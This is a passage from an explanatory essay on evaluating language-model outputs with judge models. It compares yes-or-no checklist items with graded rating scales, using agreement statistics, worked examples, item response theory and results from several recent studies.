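Some comparisons with human answers favour the broad rating. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used 250 responses to instructions, which three experts had both rated from 1 to 5 and checked against yes-or-no items. The researchers then gave both tasks to judge models. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of responses and compares how often the judge and the experts put them in the same order with how often they reverse it:

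| Format | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, no examples | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| One rating, three examples | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Yes-or-no items, each asked separately | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Yes-or-no items, all asked together | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The largest difference by far is between the last two rows, which have the same items and permitted answers. When the judges saw all the items together, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences later answers. Lee and colleagues also asked several items at once, but in pilot experiments they noticed no difference from asking them in separate requests. Both findings can be correct because the judges and items were different, but a team that copies either design should test whether asking the items together changes the answers.

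It is less certain that the yes-or-no items did worse than the rating. The caption of the results implies that tau compares answers to individual items, but the discussion attributes the low figures to the way the answers are combined into a share of "yes". If the figures concern individual items, ties limit how high tau can go. People's yes-or-no answers contain many ties, while the judge's answer is its probability of saying "yes", which can take almost any value between 0 and 1. Even a judge that ranked every "yes" above every "no" would get a tau of only 0.71 if people's answers were split evenly, or 0.57 if 80% of them were "yes". For five equally common ratings, the maximum would be 0.89. The items' 0.46 might therefore be a better performance than the rating's 0.54.

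If they concern totals, the checklist really did worse. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the unweighted share of "yes" answers is a poor summary because some items matter more than others. That is plausible, but adding weights doesn't easily solve the problem. When Lee and colleagues estimated weights for their items from people's ratings of summaries, the results improved for only two of the 12 judges.

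Another difficulty is that the items may not measure quite the same thing as the broad rating, as with the sub-checks for tone. Tau between the experts' broad ratings and their shares of "yes" answers was only a little above 0.5, even though the same experts gave both.

Huynh and colleagues also studied student essays, using graded scores in both formats, which comes close to testing the effect of splitting a criterion without making the answers binary. With examples and extra context, GPT-4o's agreement with people on argumentative essays was between 0.47 and 0.55 for the separate traits, compared with 0.44 for the broad score. On another set of essays, agreement was 0.70 for the broad score and between 0.64 and 0.70 for the traits. Splitting seemed to help when the broad instructions were complicated, and to make little difference or do some harm when they were simpler. The comparison is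 only approximate because the traits and the broad score came from different datasets with somewhat different criteria.

The table sets out what changed in each study and what its agreement figures describe:

| Study | Criteria split and more specific? | Number of questions | Permitted answers | Agreement measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | yes | from one per quality to between 20 and 35 | from ratings to yes or no | between judge models, apparently on items pooled by quality |
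| Jeong | yes | from a few dimensions to 5–8 items | from a continuous scale to three answers | between judge models, on totals |
| Huynh and colleagues, instructions | yes | from one to several | from 1–5 to yes or no | between judge and people, on items or totals |
| Huynh and colleagues, essays | split, with partly different criteria | from one to four or five | graded in both | between judge and people, on each trait |

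None of these studies changes only the answer format. The collapsing test in *CheckEval* comes closest, but in that test an analyst merged the ratings, and a judge asked for a "yes" or "no" might have put the cut-off somewhere else.

### Which items bring a judge closer to people?

A judge can also use a checklist as a reminder and give an overall verdict instead of adding up the answers. Furuhashi and colleagues, whose email items appeared earlier, tested this with eight judge models and six ways of generating checklists. The judge answered each item with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" before giving its verdict. It chose the better response in each of 885 pairs and scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5.

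The researchers suspected that judges need a checklist only for difficult cases, so they had each judge assess every case ten times without one and added the checklist only if the verdicts varied by more than a set amount. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges chose between two responses. It made no significant difference in any combination when they scored single responses.

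Whether a checklist helped also depended on the task. When comparing responses, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. When scoring single responses, four of the eight did worst with the most basic kind of checklist and better with none. No method of writing the items was best for every judge.

Furuhashi and colleagues tested which items helped by removing them one at a time and checking whether the scores of a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, moved closer to people's scores or further away. In the checklists that had made the judge less accurate, about 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that the scores improved without them, though the effect of a single item was usually small.

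The harmful items mostly looked sensible. The researchers read a sample of 102 and considered more than 85% usable, and 77% of the usable ones matched criteria in checklists that people had written. Of the helpful items they read, about 60% restated a key requirement of the task, and about 30% covered something important that the task didn't state. It is therefore hard to tell from an item's wording alone whether it will bring a judge's ratings closer to people's.

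The human scores may be part of the problem. For the single responses, annotators' scores correlated at 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three annotators' scores would have a reliability of only about 0.62 on the easier set. An item could look harmful because it moved the judge's score away from an average that was itself wrong. Furuhashi and colleagues draw a similar lesson and call for clearer criteria for human raters too.

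Some of their items also resemble the precise-looking substitutes for "professional". When the request was for advice on working productively from home, one method produced the item "Are the suggestions in the response actionable and clear?" A longer checklist instead had an item on whether the response gave guidance on setting goals or prioritising tasks, which one empty sentence about the importance of setting goals could satisfy.

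## What changes when only the answer format changes?

Testing the effect of yes-or-no answers alone requires keeping the items, outputs and raters the same and changing only the permitted answers. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a large comparison of two answers with three, but no rater had to choose between two. As in the *CheckEval* test, the two-answer results came from merging graded answers afterwards. People and judge models agreed far better with two answers than with three, and the paper concludes that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power". However, the comparison shows only how merging answers affects agreement figures.

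### How merging answers raises agreement

The benchmark tests AI systems that search the web and write long research reports. Experts wrote 2,593 items for 101 tasks, and three commercial systems produced 303 reports. Nine annotators and three judge models marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0 in the score. Agreement between the annotators and the judge models, measured by macro F1, was 0.53 to 0.57 with these three answers and 0.72 to 0.76 when the researchers counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

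An invented example shows how merging can produce a rise of this size. Suppose people and a judge model each give one of the three answers to the same 100 items:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: satisfied | 35 | 8 | 2 |
| People: partial | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| People: not satisfied | 2 | 8 | 20 |

The two sides agree on 62 of 100 items. In 18 of the 38 disagreements, one side answered "partial" and the other "not satisfied". If both answers count as "no", those 18 disagreements disappear and agreement rises to 80%.

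Macro F1 rises even more, from 0.57 to 0.80. The F1 score for "satisfied" stays at 0.78, because merging the other two answers doesn't affect it. But a single score of 0.82 for "no" replaces the scores for "partial" (0.29) and "not satisfied" (0.65), which raises the average.

An analyst could also have counted "partial" as "yes". And if the raters had faced a forced choice from the start, those who would have answered "partial" might have picked either answer. The last column assumes that they pick at random:

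| | Three answers | "Partial" counts as "no" | "Partial" counts as "yes" | "Partial" raters pick at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 62% | 80% | 78% | about 76% |
| Macro F1 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

All three ways of reducing the answers to two raise agreement. Merging "partial" into "no" raises it most in this example because it removes the 18 disagreements between "partial" and "not satisfied", while merging it into "yes" removes the 16 between "partial" and "satisfied". Real raters who are forced to choose may not choose at random. Their answers might agree as well as merged ones if they follow a shared rule, or agree less if they have different habits.

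The judge's "partial" has a low F1 score, but it is still a useful guide to how much credit people will give. In the example, people also answered "partial" for only 7 of the 23 items that the judge called "partial". But their average credit for those items was 0.50, compared with 0.87 for items the judge called "satisfied" and 0.22 for items it called "not satisfied". Merging "partial" with another answer discards this information about credit.

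The scores in *ResearchRubrics* give a rough idea of how common partial verdicts were. Google's Gemini Deep Research dropped from 67.7% to 61.5% when "partially satisfied" was merged into "not satisfied". Each partial verdict had earned half its item's weight, so such verdicts must have covered at least 12% of the total weight of the positive items. For Perplexity's system, which dropped from 56.6% to 48.7%, the figure is at least 16%. The true shares may be higher because the benchmark also has items for faults, and merging raises scores on those by removing the penalty for faults that are only partly present.

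Sharma and colleagues are right that half marks did not help rank the three systems. Gemini came first, OpenAI's system second and Perplexity's third in both formats, and the gaps were slightly wider with two answers. The simpler scores would have been enough for someone choosing between these products. But to a developer using them, a new version that turned many failures into partial successes would look no better than the old one.

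### When the choice of measure decides the result

The example also shows why it is difficult to compare agreement across formats. Ordinary kappa, used in the *CheckEval* comparison, ignores how far apart two answers are. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement by the square of the distance between the answers, so on a five-point scale a split between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as a split between 3 and 4. Weighted kappa is 0.66 for the three-answer table and 0.60 for the merged answers. Merging therefore made agreement slightly worse by weighted kappa, although it improved agreement by ordinary kappa.

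The same thing happened with real ratings in a study of chat assistants that remember facts about their users. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, looked at two faults: leakage, where an assistant brings up irrelevant memories, and sycophancy, where it defers to beliefs that it remembers the user holding. A judge model scored the severity of each fault from 1 to 5, and a human annotator scored about 50 of the same answers for each fault. The researchers then treated 3 and above as a failure:

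| | Same score | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Same verdict after the cut | Kappa after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 54% | 88% | 0.63 | 79% | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy | 54% | 84% | 0.73 | 78% | 0.54 |

Raw agreement rose by about 25 percentage points, while the chance-corrected figures fell. Most disagreements were by a single point. With the cut between 2 and 3, a disagreement such as 4 against 5 disappears, while 2 against 3 becomes a yes against a no. Pulipaka and colleagues had chosen a five-point rubric after a trial on 30 samples, in which it did better than longer ones of up to ten points. That trial did not include a yes-or-no version.

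*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a result that seems to favour yes-or-no items. Five raters judging chatbot answers for sycophancy agreed more on whether an answer was sycophantic (average kappa 0.58) than on its severity from 1 to 5 (0.21). If the lower figure is ordinary kappa, as it seems to be, some of the gap comes from the measure. The evidence is also thin, because the study used 73 answers, only nine of which counted as sycophantic, and the raters were not independent of the author.

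In one medical study, however, agreement was higher on a graded scale than on a yes-or-no question. In *RECITE*, Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026) had language models revise the rules on who may join a clinical trial. GPT-4o scored each revision against the one the trial had adopted, from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (fully equivalent). On this scale, weighted kappa between GPT-4o and ten experts averaged 0.694. On the yes-or-no question of whether the revision was acceptable, ordinary kappa averaged only 0.292 and varied about three times as much. Ro and Abbasi-Asl therefore use the graded score as their main result.

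The two figures are not directly comparable, for the reason already given, but the drop is much larger than in the invented table or in *PersistBench*. The position of the threshold may explain part of it. Ro and Abbasi-Asl count a score of 3 or more as acceptable, and the best models averaged 3.0. If many revisions score close to 3, a one-point difference will often reverse the verdict. A yes-or-no item works best when few outputs are near the threshold, but an evaluator can't be sure of that in advance. As models improve, the typical output may also move towards or past a threshold that used to be far away.

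### How much information a cut removes

Besides agreement, evaluators want the answers to predict something, such as whether the recipient of an email will be satisfied with it. The psychologist Jacob Cohen pointed out in 1983 that cutting a continuous measure in two weakens such predictions by an amount that can be calculated.

Let X be an email's degree of professionalism, on a scale where the degrees follow a bell curve, and let Y be the recipient's satisfaction. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose that Y rises with X along a straight line, apart from random variation, with correlation ρ. A grader answers "yes" (1) when X is above a cut-off z and "no" (0) otherwise, so a share p of the emails gets a "yes".

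The correlation between the answer and Y is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The calculation has three steps:

1. The covariance between the answer and X is the average of X times the answer, because X has mean 0. Only emails above z contribute, and adding up their values gives φ(z), the height of the bell curve at z.
2. Y rises by ρ, on average, for each unit of X. The covariance between the answer and Y is therefore ρφ(z).
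3. The standard deviation of an answer that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)), and that of Y is 1.

Putting these together gives:

correlation after the cut = ρ × φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

If half the emails get a "yes", z is 0 and φ(z) is about 0.40. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.80, so a correlation of 0.50 would shrink to 0.40. If only 10% get a "yes", z is 1.28 and φ(z) is about 0.18, and the factor is 0.58. The same reasoning works for longer scales, since a five-point score is the sum of four cuts:

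| Permitted answers | Share of the correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| Two, with 10% or 90% "yes" | 0.58 |
| Two, with 20% or 80% "yes" | 0.70 |
| Two, with 50% "yes" | 0.80 |
| Three, all equally common | 0.89 |
| Five, all equally common | 0.94 |

Adding one middle answer to a yes-or-no item recovers nearly half of what an even split loses, and each further answer adds less. The rows with uneven splits matter because many checklist items are easy to pass. When 90% of outputs satisfy an item, raters can easily agree on it, but it gives little information about how good an output is.

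The loss also increases the number of cases needed to detect a weak correlation, which grows with the inverse of the correlation's square. A yes-or-no answer with an even split needs about 1.6 times as many emails as the uncut measure, and one with a 10/90 split needs about 2.9 times as many. This seems to contradict Husain's argument that ratings require larger samples than binary answers.

Husain could reply that the calculation starts from a perfect measure, while his complaint is that people use rating scales inconsistently. By the standard formula, random error reduces a rating's correlation to √r times its error-free value, where r is the rating's reliability. But a yes-or-no answer also starts from an imperfect impression, so its correlation is reduced both by random error and by the split into two categories. With an even split, it keeps more of the correlation than a fine-grained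 rating only if the rating's reliability is below 0.64 times that of the impression behind the yes-or-no answer. If that impression has a reliability of 0.8, for example, the rating's would have to be below about 0.51. A badly worded scale might be that unreliable, but the evaluator would need evidence that it is.

The formula also assumes that differences matter over the whole range. A yes-or-no item on whether an email names a date loses no information, because there are no intermediate degrees. And if the company only sends or blocks each email, small differences between excellent emails may not matter.

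In the table of 100 items, the judge's three-level scores correlate with people's at 0.66. Changing "partial" to "no" in the judge's scores, but not in people's, lowers the correlation to 0.62. The loss is small, but merging raised agreement from 62% to 80% in the same data, so higher agreement does not guarantee more informative answers.

### What judge models do with a longer scale

The calculation assumes that raters use all the answers available to them, and judge models don't always do so. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge CHARM-100, a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels, on ordered scales for satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity. It gave exactly the right score in only 38% to 58% of cases, but was within one step of it in 85% to 93%. Its answers clustered towards the ends of the scales, whereas human annotators,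 in Husain's experience, choose the middle when a decision is hard.

When a judge rarely uses the middle of a longer scale, the scale works more like a yes-or-no question, so the evaluator learns less from the extra answer options than the calculation predicts. The judge's scores still put the conversations in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of about 0.70 to 0.79 for the four qualities.

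CHARM-100 has one yes-or-no item, on factual accuracy, which the judge got right in 87% of cases. Factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness, so this result doesn't show that binary items are more reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using these results to rank the formats.

The sixth item concerned length and had unordered categories. The judge was right in 81% of cases overall, but it recognised 70% of the responses that were too brief and only 14% of those that were too long. A yes-or-no item on whether the length is appropriate would have put both faults under "no", and nobody could have told from the answers that the judge was missing most of the overlong responses.

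The numbers on a scale can also affect scores even when they don't limit the available answers. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the students' and models' average scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and falls if one group is consistently more generous. The correlation was 0.853 for the 0–5 scale, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100.

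The shortest scale did best, but this isn't evidence for having fewer answers, because raters could give fractions on every scale. Someone torn between 3 and 4 could answer 3.5, so only the range of the numbers changed. The ranking of the scales also varied between benchmarks, each of which contributed just 25 items. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and the 0–100 scale did best for judging how similar in meaning two sentences are.

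In principle, a judge model's scores should reflect the same degree of quality on any of these scales. The models came close to this on sentence similarity, where the intraclass correlation between a model's own scores on the three scales averaged 0.94. On MT-Bench it averaged 0.74, and it was only 0.48 for the smallest model, Mistral 7B. So on open-ended qualities, the format may change the judgement as well as how it is expressed. An analyst who merges existing scores can't detect this, because those scores all came from one format.

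Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged computer-generated language more consistently on fine-grained or continuous scales than on coarse or binary ones. They also cite psychological work on rating scales, including Preston and Colman (2000), as evidence that the number of points can affect both reliability and how people respond. These studies don't establish that the same is true of checklists, whose items are usually narrower than the questions studied. But given their results, it is unwise to assume that yes-or-no answers are reliable by default and that more options only add noise.

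### The same items in three formats

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, come closest to testing this directly. They invented 12 cloud computing systems with known security problems and prepared 24 correct reports on them and 48 with one deliberate flaw each, such as a missed problem or an exaggerated one. Judge models then applied the same items in three ways. They answered each item yes or no, scored each from 1 to 5, or read all the items as one paragraph and gave a single verdict. A report passed the first version only if every answer was "yes", and the second only if every score was at least 4.

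The researchers tried this with six items per system that they had written by hand and with twelve that a language model had written. The figures are for one judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and show the share of correct reports that passed:

| | Yes or no | Scored 1–5 | One paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written items | 95.8% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Twelve model-written items | 4.2% | 8.3% | 4.2% |

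Every version caught all the flawed reports. With 24 correct reports and two runs, each verdict counts for about 2 percentage points, so the format changed one or two verdicts out of 48. The content of the items made a difference of around 90 points. The model-written items mostly failed correct reports for omitting things the task never required, such as advice on how to fix a problem.

Changing the judge also made little difference. With the yes-or-no format, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports on the hand-written items. Asgari and colleagues conclude that an evaluator who finds a checklist too strict or too lenient should look at its items before replacing the judge.

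That advice is sound for checklists like theirs, but the result is weaker evidence about graded qualities. A typical item was whether the report identified a particular storage account as exposing payroll data to the public. Like the item on whether an email names a date, it leaves little room for borderline cases. Judges will mostly score such an item 1 or 5, and a cutoff at 4 then reproduces the yes-or-no answers. An item on tone would be a harder test, since a chatty email might well get a 3 from one judge and a 4 from another.

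The judges did diverge when the question became broader. In another condition, they ignored the specific items and rated the reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities: whether the claims had support, whether the report was complete, and whether someone could act on it. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Since all the reports were correct, the spread shows how readily each model gives a 5, which is threshold disagreement between judges or something very close to it.

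Lowering the pass mark would pass more correct reports but also more bad ones. Of the reports that had missed a security problem, Sonnet passed none at a mark of 5, 58.3% at 4 and 95.8% at 3. Because the scores are recorded, the evaluator can at least see this trade-off and choose a mark for each judge. If the judges had answered only "yes" or "no", each would have applied its own mark without recording it.

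Removing the scale did not solve the problem either. When the judges were asked only whether a report was correct, all three passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a problem. The question included no instruction to check for completeness. Judges answering a broad yes-or-no question can therefore agree perfectly on good outputs and still miss an important fault in bad ones.

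### Where the format did matter

The format mattered much more on RAGTruth, a public collection of answers and summaries that language models wrote from source texts. Human annotators had marked which ones contained unsupported claims. Asgari and colleagues had a language model write ten general items about faithfulness to the source and applied them to 160 responses, half of which the annotators had found faithful. Of the faithful responses, 41% passed when the items were a yes-or-no checklist, and 75% passed when the same items were written as a single paragraph.

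Some of the items here did concern matters of degree. One forbade conclusions and generalisations that go beyond what the source "directly supports", and 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed it, depending on the run. An answer that draws on several passages has to combine them, and whether the result goes beyond the source is a matter of judgement. The annotators had accepted this kind of light inference, but a judge that has to give a separate verdict on it may answer "no".

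Under the all-must-pass rule, one such "no" fails the response. If ten items each wrongly failed 5% of the faithful responses, independently of one another, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of those responses would pass. Asgari and colleagues think this rule explains the difference, because a judge reading the paragraph can excuse one doubtful inference if the rest of the response is sound. That is plausible, but the paragraph changes two things at once, since the judge no longer gives separate answers and also decides how much each doubt should count.

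A result from the security reports supports their explanation. One model-written checklist passed only 5.6% of the correct reports, and three rounds of rewording its items didn't change that figure. When the researchers kept all the judge's answers but allowed one "no" per report, 69.4% passed.

### A vague item that did useful work

Sharma and colleagues object to partial credit because it introduces ambiguity, and evaluators often object to vague items for the same reason. Asgari and colleagues tested what happens when a model acts on that objection. They first improved a model-written checklist by showing the model 36 reports with the correct verdicts, which raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to just over 80%. The improved checklist included the open question "does the report mention every other real weakness in the inventory?" It is hard to say exactly what counts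 as a real weakness, but the item caught all 12 test reports that left out a problem nobody had anticipated when writing the checklist.

The researchers then asked language models to review the checklist for ambiguity and gaps, without giving them any correct verdicts to learn from. Opus deleted the open question for nearly every system, and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". After four rounds, the checklist caught only 25% of the unanticipated omissions in one run and 8% in another. Sonnet kept the question but narrowed it to a list of the weaknesses it expected, which also reduced the figure to 25%. The list was more precise, so it could not catch weaknesses Sonnet hadn't thought of.

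To see what such reviews generally removed, Asgari and colleagues calculated how much each item contributed. If three items fail a report, each gets a third of the credit if the report was flawed, or a third of the blame if it was correct. A unique catch is a flawed report that only one item fails, so deleting that item would let the report pass. Of the 186 items the models deleted, 78 had made at least one unique catch and only two had wrongly failed a correct report.

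The security reports are artificial, all the judges and reviewers were Claude models, and there were only 12 unanticipated omissions. Other models might delete different items. But the fall from 12 catches to three or one is too large to be explained by a few stray answers. Evaluators can also check whether an item fails correct reports, and the open question, despite its wording, had failed none. An item is suspect if it splits raters or fails good outputs, and vague wording alone doesn't show that it does either.

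## Can many yes-or-no answers add up to a measure of degree?

One yes-or-no answer about tone loses the difference between a fairly professional email and a very professional one, but combining many answers may recover it. An evaluator can ask several questions about the same email, ask several raters the same question, or measure the probability that a single judge model assigned to "yes". Each method depends on conditions that the evaluator can't check from the final score.

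### Items with different thresholds

Suppose a checklist has five questions, which ask whether an email's tone is professional enough for a teammate, the writer's manager, another department, a client and a court. The thresholds for a "yes" are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, in that order, on a scale of professionalism from 0 to 1, and the grader makes no errors. An email at 0.3 gets one "yes", an email at 0.55 gets three and an email at 0.7 gets four. The number of "yes" answers rises with how professional the tone is, although each answer is only yes or no.

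Now suppose all five items have their threshold at 0.5. This can easily happen if they ask whether the tone is professional, businesslike, suitable for work and so on. The totals become 0, 5 and 5, so the checklist gives no more information than a single yes-or-no question.

| Degree of the email | Different thresholds | All thresholds at 0.5 | All at 0.5, with reading errors (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
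| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

In the last column, the grader's impression varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.15. These errors make items with identical thresholds more informative, because an email at 0.55 gets more mistaken "no" answers than one at 0.7. But the errors help only near the threshold. Emails at 0.9 and 1 would both score almost exactly 5, and a more careful grader would bring the totals back towards 0, 5 and 5. A checklist that measures degree over a wide range, or with careful graders, therefore needs items of different difficulty.

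The items also have to concern one quality. The five items with different thresholds form a Guttman scale, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman. On a perfect Guttman scale, an output that passes one item also passes every easier one, so readers can tell from the total exactly which items it passed. Five yes-or-no items can be answered in 32 ways, but only six of those are possible on a perfect scale. If a grader finds the formal email professional enough for a client but too stiff for a teammate, the email has passed a harder item and failed an easier one. Many such results would suggest that the items measure more than one quality.

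Most checklists aren't meant to be Guttman scales. An email that lacks a date and one that lacks the sender's name may each meet two of three requirements, but that doesn't make them equally professional. Their totals count the requirements met, which is often what an evaluator wants to know.

Even a perfect scale gives only a rough order. Emails at 0.62 and 0.78 both get four "yes" answers, and the distance between one total and the next depends on where the thresholds fall.

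### Estimating the difficulty of each item

Real answers contain errors, so statisticians replace the sharp thresholds with curves. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, the chance of a "yes" depends on the output's quality θ, the item's difficulty b and its discrimination a:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An output whose quality equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of a "yes". The higher the item's discrimination, the more sharply that chance rises as quality improves. The curve has nearly the same shape as the share of "yes" answers in the threshold model, where the average threshold corresponds to difficulty and a small spread of thresholds corresponds to high discrimination. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) derives the curve in the same way, by assuming that the judge forms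 a continuous impression but reports only whether it is above or below a cut-off.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, fitted this model to a judge model's answers about whether documents were relevant to a search query. They wrote five questions of increasing strictness. The last three columns use their estimates to calculate the chance of a "yes" for documents of low, middling and high relevance:

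| Question about the document | Difficulty | Discrimination | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is its topic clearly related? | −2.57 | 1.17 | 66% | 95% | over 99% |
| Does it contain specific, useful information? | −2.00 | 1.05 | 50% | 89% | 99% |
| Does it discuss the particular entity or detail? | −0.25 | 0.94 | 16% | 56% | 89% |
| Does it directly answer the main question? | 0.71 | 1.16 | 4% | 30% | 82% |
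| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 0.69 | 1% | 6% | 19% |
| Average number of "yes" answers | | | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The total keeps rising because the items' difficulties are spread out. The items also seem to measure mostly one quality. Correlations between pairs of items averaged 0.60 in absolute value, but this average fell to 0.12 once the researchers accounted for the document's overall relevance.

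The spread of the criteria seems to matter in practice too. Schmidt and colleagues tried fifteen other versions of the checklist when comparing search systems. Clear differences between systems reversed only with versions that ignored the query or put all the criteria at one end of the scale.

The question about depth separated documents least sharply. By the formula, the chance of a "yes" rises from 25% to 75% over 3.2 units of relevance, compared with 1.9 for the question about the topic. The phrase "in depth" leaves the threshold open, but one item isn't enough to show that this vagueness made the rise more gradual.

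Five yes-or-no answers still leave many documents tied, so the researchers had the judge rank documents for the same query by comparing them with each other. They used the yes-or-no answers only to put the rankings for different queries on a common scale of relevance. This raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80.

One five-level rating could provide as much statistical information as four yes-or-no items, if its levels are meaningful and far enough apart. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) adds up the information an item provides over the whole quality scale. In the two-parameter model, this total equals the discrimination parameter a for a yes-or-no item, and it can reach (L − 1) × a for an item with L levels.

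### Do the items measure one quality?

The same total can come from different patterns of answers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quality that best explains the whole pattern instead of adding up points. With equal discriminations and the formula above, this gives no finer scores than counting, because all outputs with the same number of "yes" answers get the same estimate. When the researchers instead used Φ, the S-shaped curve from the threshold model, 83% of such ties disappeared for medical tasks and 39% for science tasks.

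The two curves are so similar that it would be hard to tell which is correct. An evaluator should therefore check the extra distinctions against people's judgements before treating them as real differences in quality.

Yazdani and colleagues also tested how much the answers have in common by hiding one answer and predicting it from the others. Given one response that met the hidden item and one that didn't, the prediction ranked the one that met it higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a perfect Guttman scale, the response that met the item would never have fewer "yes" answers on the other items. These checklists fell well short of that, either because the items measured partly different things or because the judge made errors.

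The Kuder–Richardson coefficient is a common check on whether items belong together. It is high when outputs that pass one item tend to pass the others, but it does not show whether the verdicts are correct. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short answers to science questions from known components, so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain. The coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge model's verdicts and the correct ones, although the judge had made errors.

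In Zhu's simulations, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same error rate, depending on how much the outputs differed in quality. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the items are unrelated or the judge unreliable, because the outputs may just have been about equally good.

### When a single "no" fails the output

The rule for combining answers can discard the information about degree that the items recorded. If an email must pass every item, the emails at 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7 all fail the checklist with different thresholds, because none is professional enough for a court. If the grader makes no errors, only the hardest item affects the result.

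Errors make the rule stricter as the checklist grows. If each of k items wrongly fails a good output with probability e, and the errors are independent, the share of good outputs that pass is:

share passing = (1 − e)ᵏ

If each item wrongly fails 5% of good outputs and the errors are independent, 86% of good outputs pass all the items on a three-item checklist, compared with the 60% already calculated for ten items and 21% for thirty. For 95% to pass all ten items, each item could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of good outputs. But if the errors always fell on the same outputs, 95% would pass a checklist of any length at the 5% error rate. Results in practice will usually lie between these extremes, since a judge's errors on different items are often related.

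*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet tasks, ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion. Tasks have 3 to 30 criteria, with an average of about 11, so the same rate of grading errors per criterion could affect some tasks far more than others. But many criteria name an expected value, and some state an accepted tolerance, which should make grading errors much less common than on an item about tone.

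A judge can also be too lenient. The judge in Zhu's study wrongly rejected 0.1% of the elements that were present, so about 99% of complete answers would pass all ten items. But it accepted 10.4% of the absent ones, so an answer missing one element would pass about one time in ten. A single accuracy figure would not show whether the judge was too strict with complete answers or too lenient with nearly complete ones. Zhu also found that five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

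Whether the rule is appropriate depends on what a failed item means. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives an output 0 if it fails any mandatory item and between 0.40 and 1 otherwise. *KWBench* argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it is written. This is convincing for a discount rate. But if a professional tone were mandatory, the judge's uncertain verdict on the chatty email could determine whether it scored 0 or at least 0.40.

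The share of items met has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when an attempt fails. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes three attempts by AI agents at the same sales-analysis task. All three failed the official test, but their checklist scores were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. In the best attempt, the agent's log showed that it had met all nine requirements, but the saved file failed the test. The researchers counted that failure as an unmet tenth item, so the score was 0.9. A developer would want to know how close the attempt came, but the file might be useless to a customer.

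Qin and colleagues also compared attempts with and without a set of extra instructions. In 879 pairs the official pass-or-fail result was the same, but the checklist score rose by more than 0.10 in about 21% of them and fell by more than 0.10 in about 19%. The checklist score therefore captured changes that the official result missed. Evaluators can report both kinds of result. *FinFIRST* (2026) does this for financial research, calculating an unweighted share, a weighted score and an all-must-pass rate from the same 701 items, with no extra judging.

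### The share of raters who answer "yes"

Different raters can supply the different thresholds that a single item lacks. In the threshold model, the share of "yes" answers rises with an email's degree of professionalism, so an analyst can work backwards from the share to the degree:

x = μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(share)

Here μ is the average threshold, σ is the total spread, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the S-shaped curve. With the earlier values of μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.15, a share of 75% gives a degree of 0.60.

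The share of raters who answer yes can measure degree only because the raters disagree. If training gave them all the same threshold and removed their errors, every email would get either 0% or 100%, and a hundred raters would provide no more information than one. Training that makes verdicts more consistent can therefore make the share a worse measure of degree.

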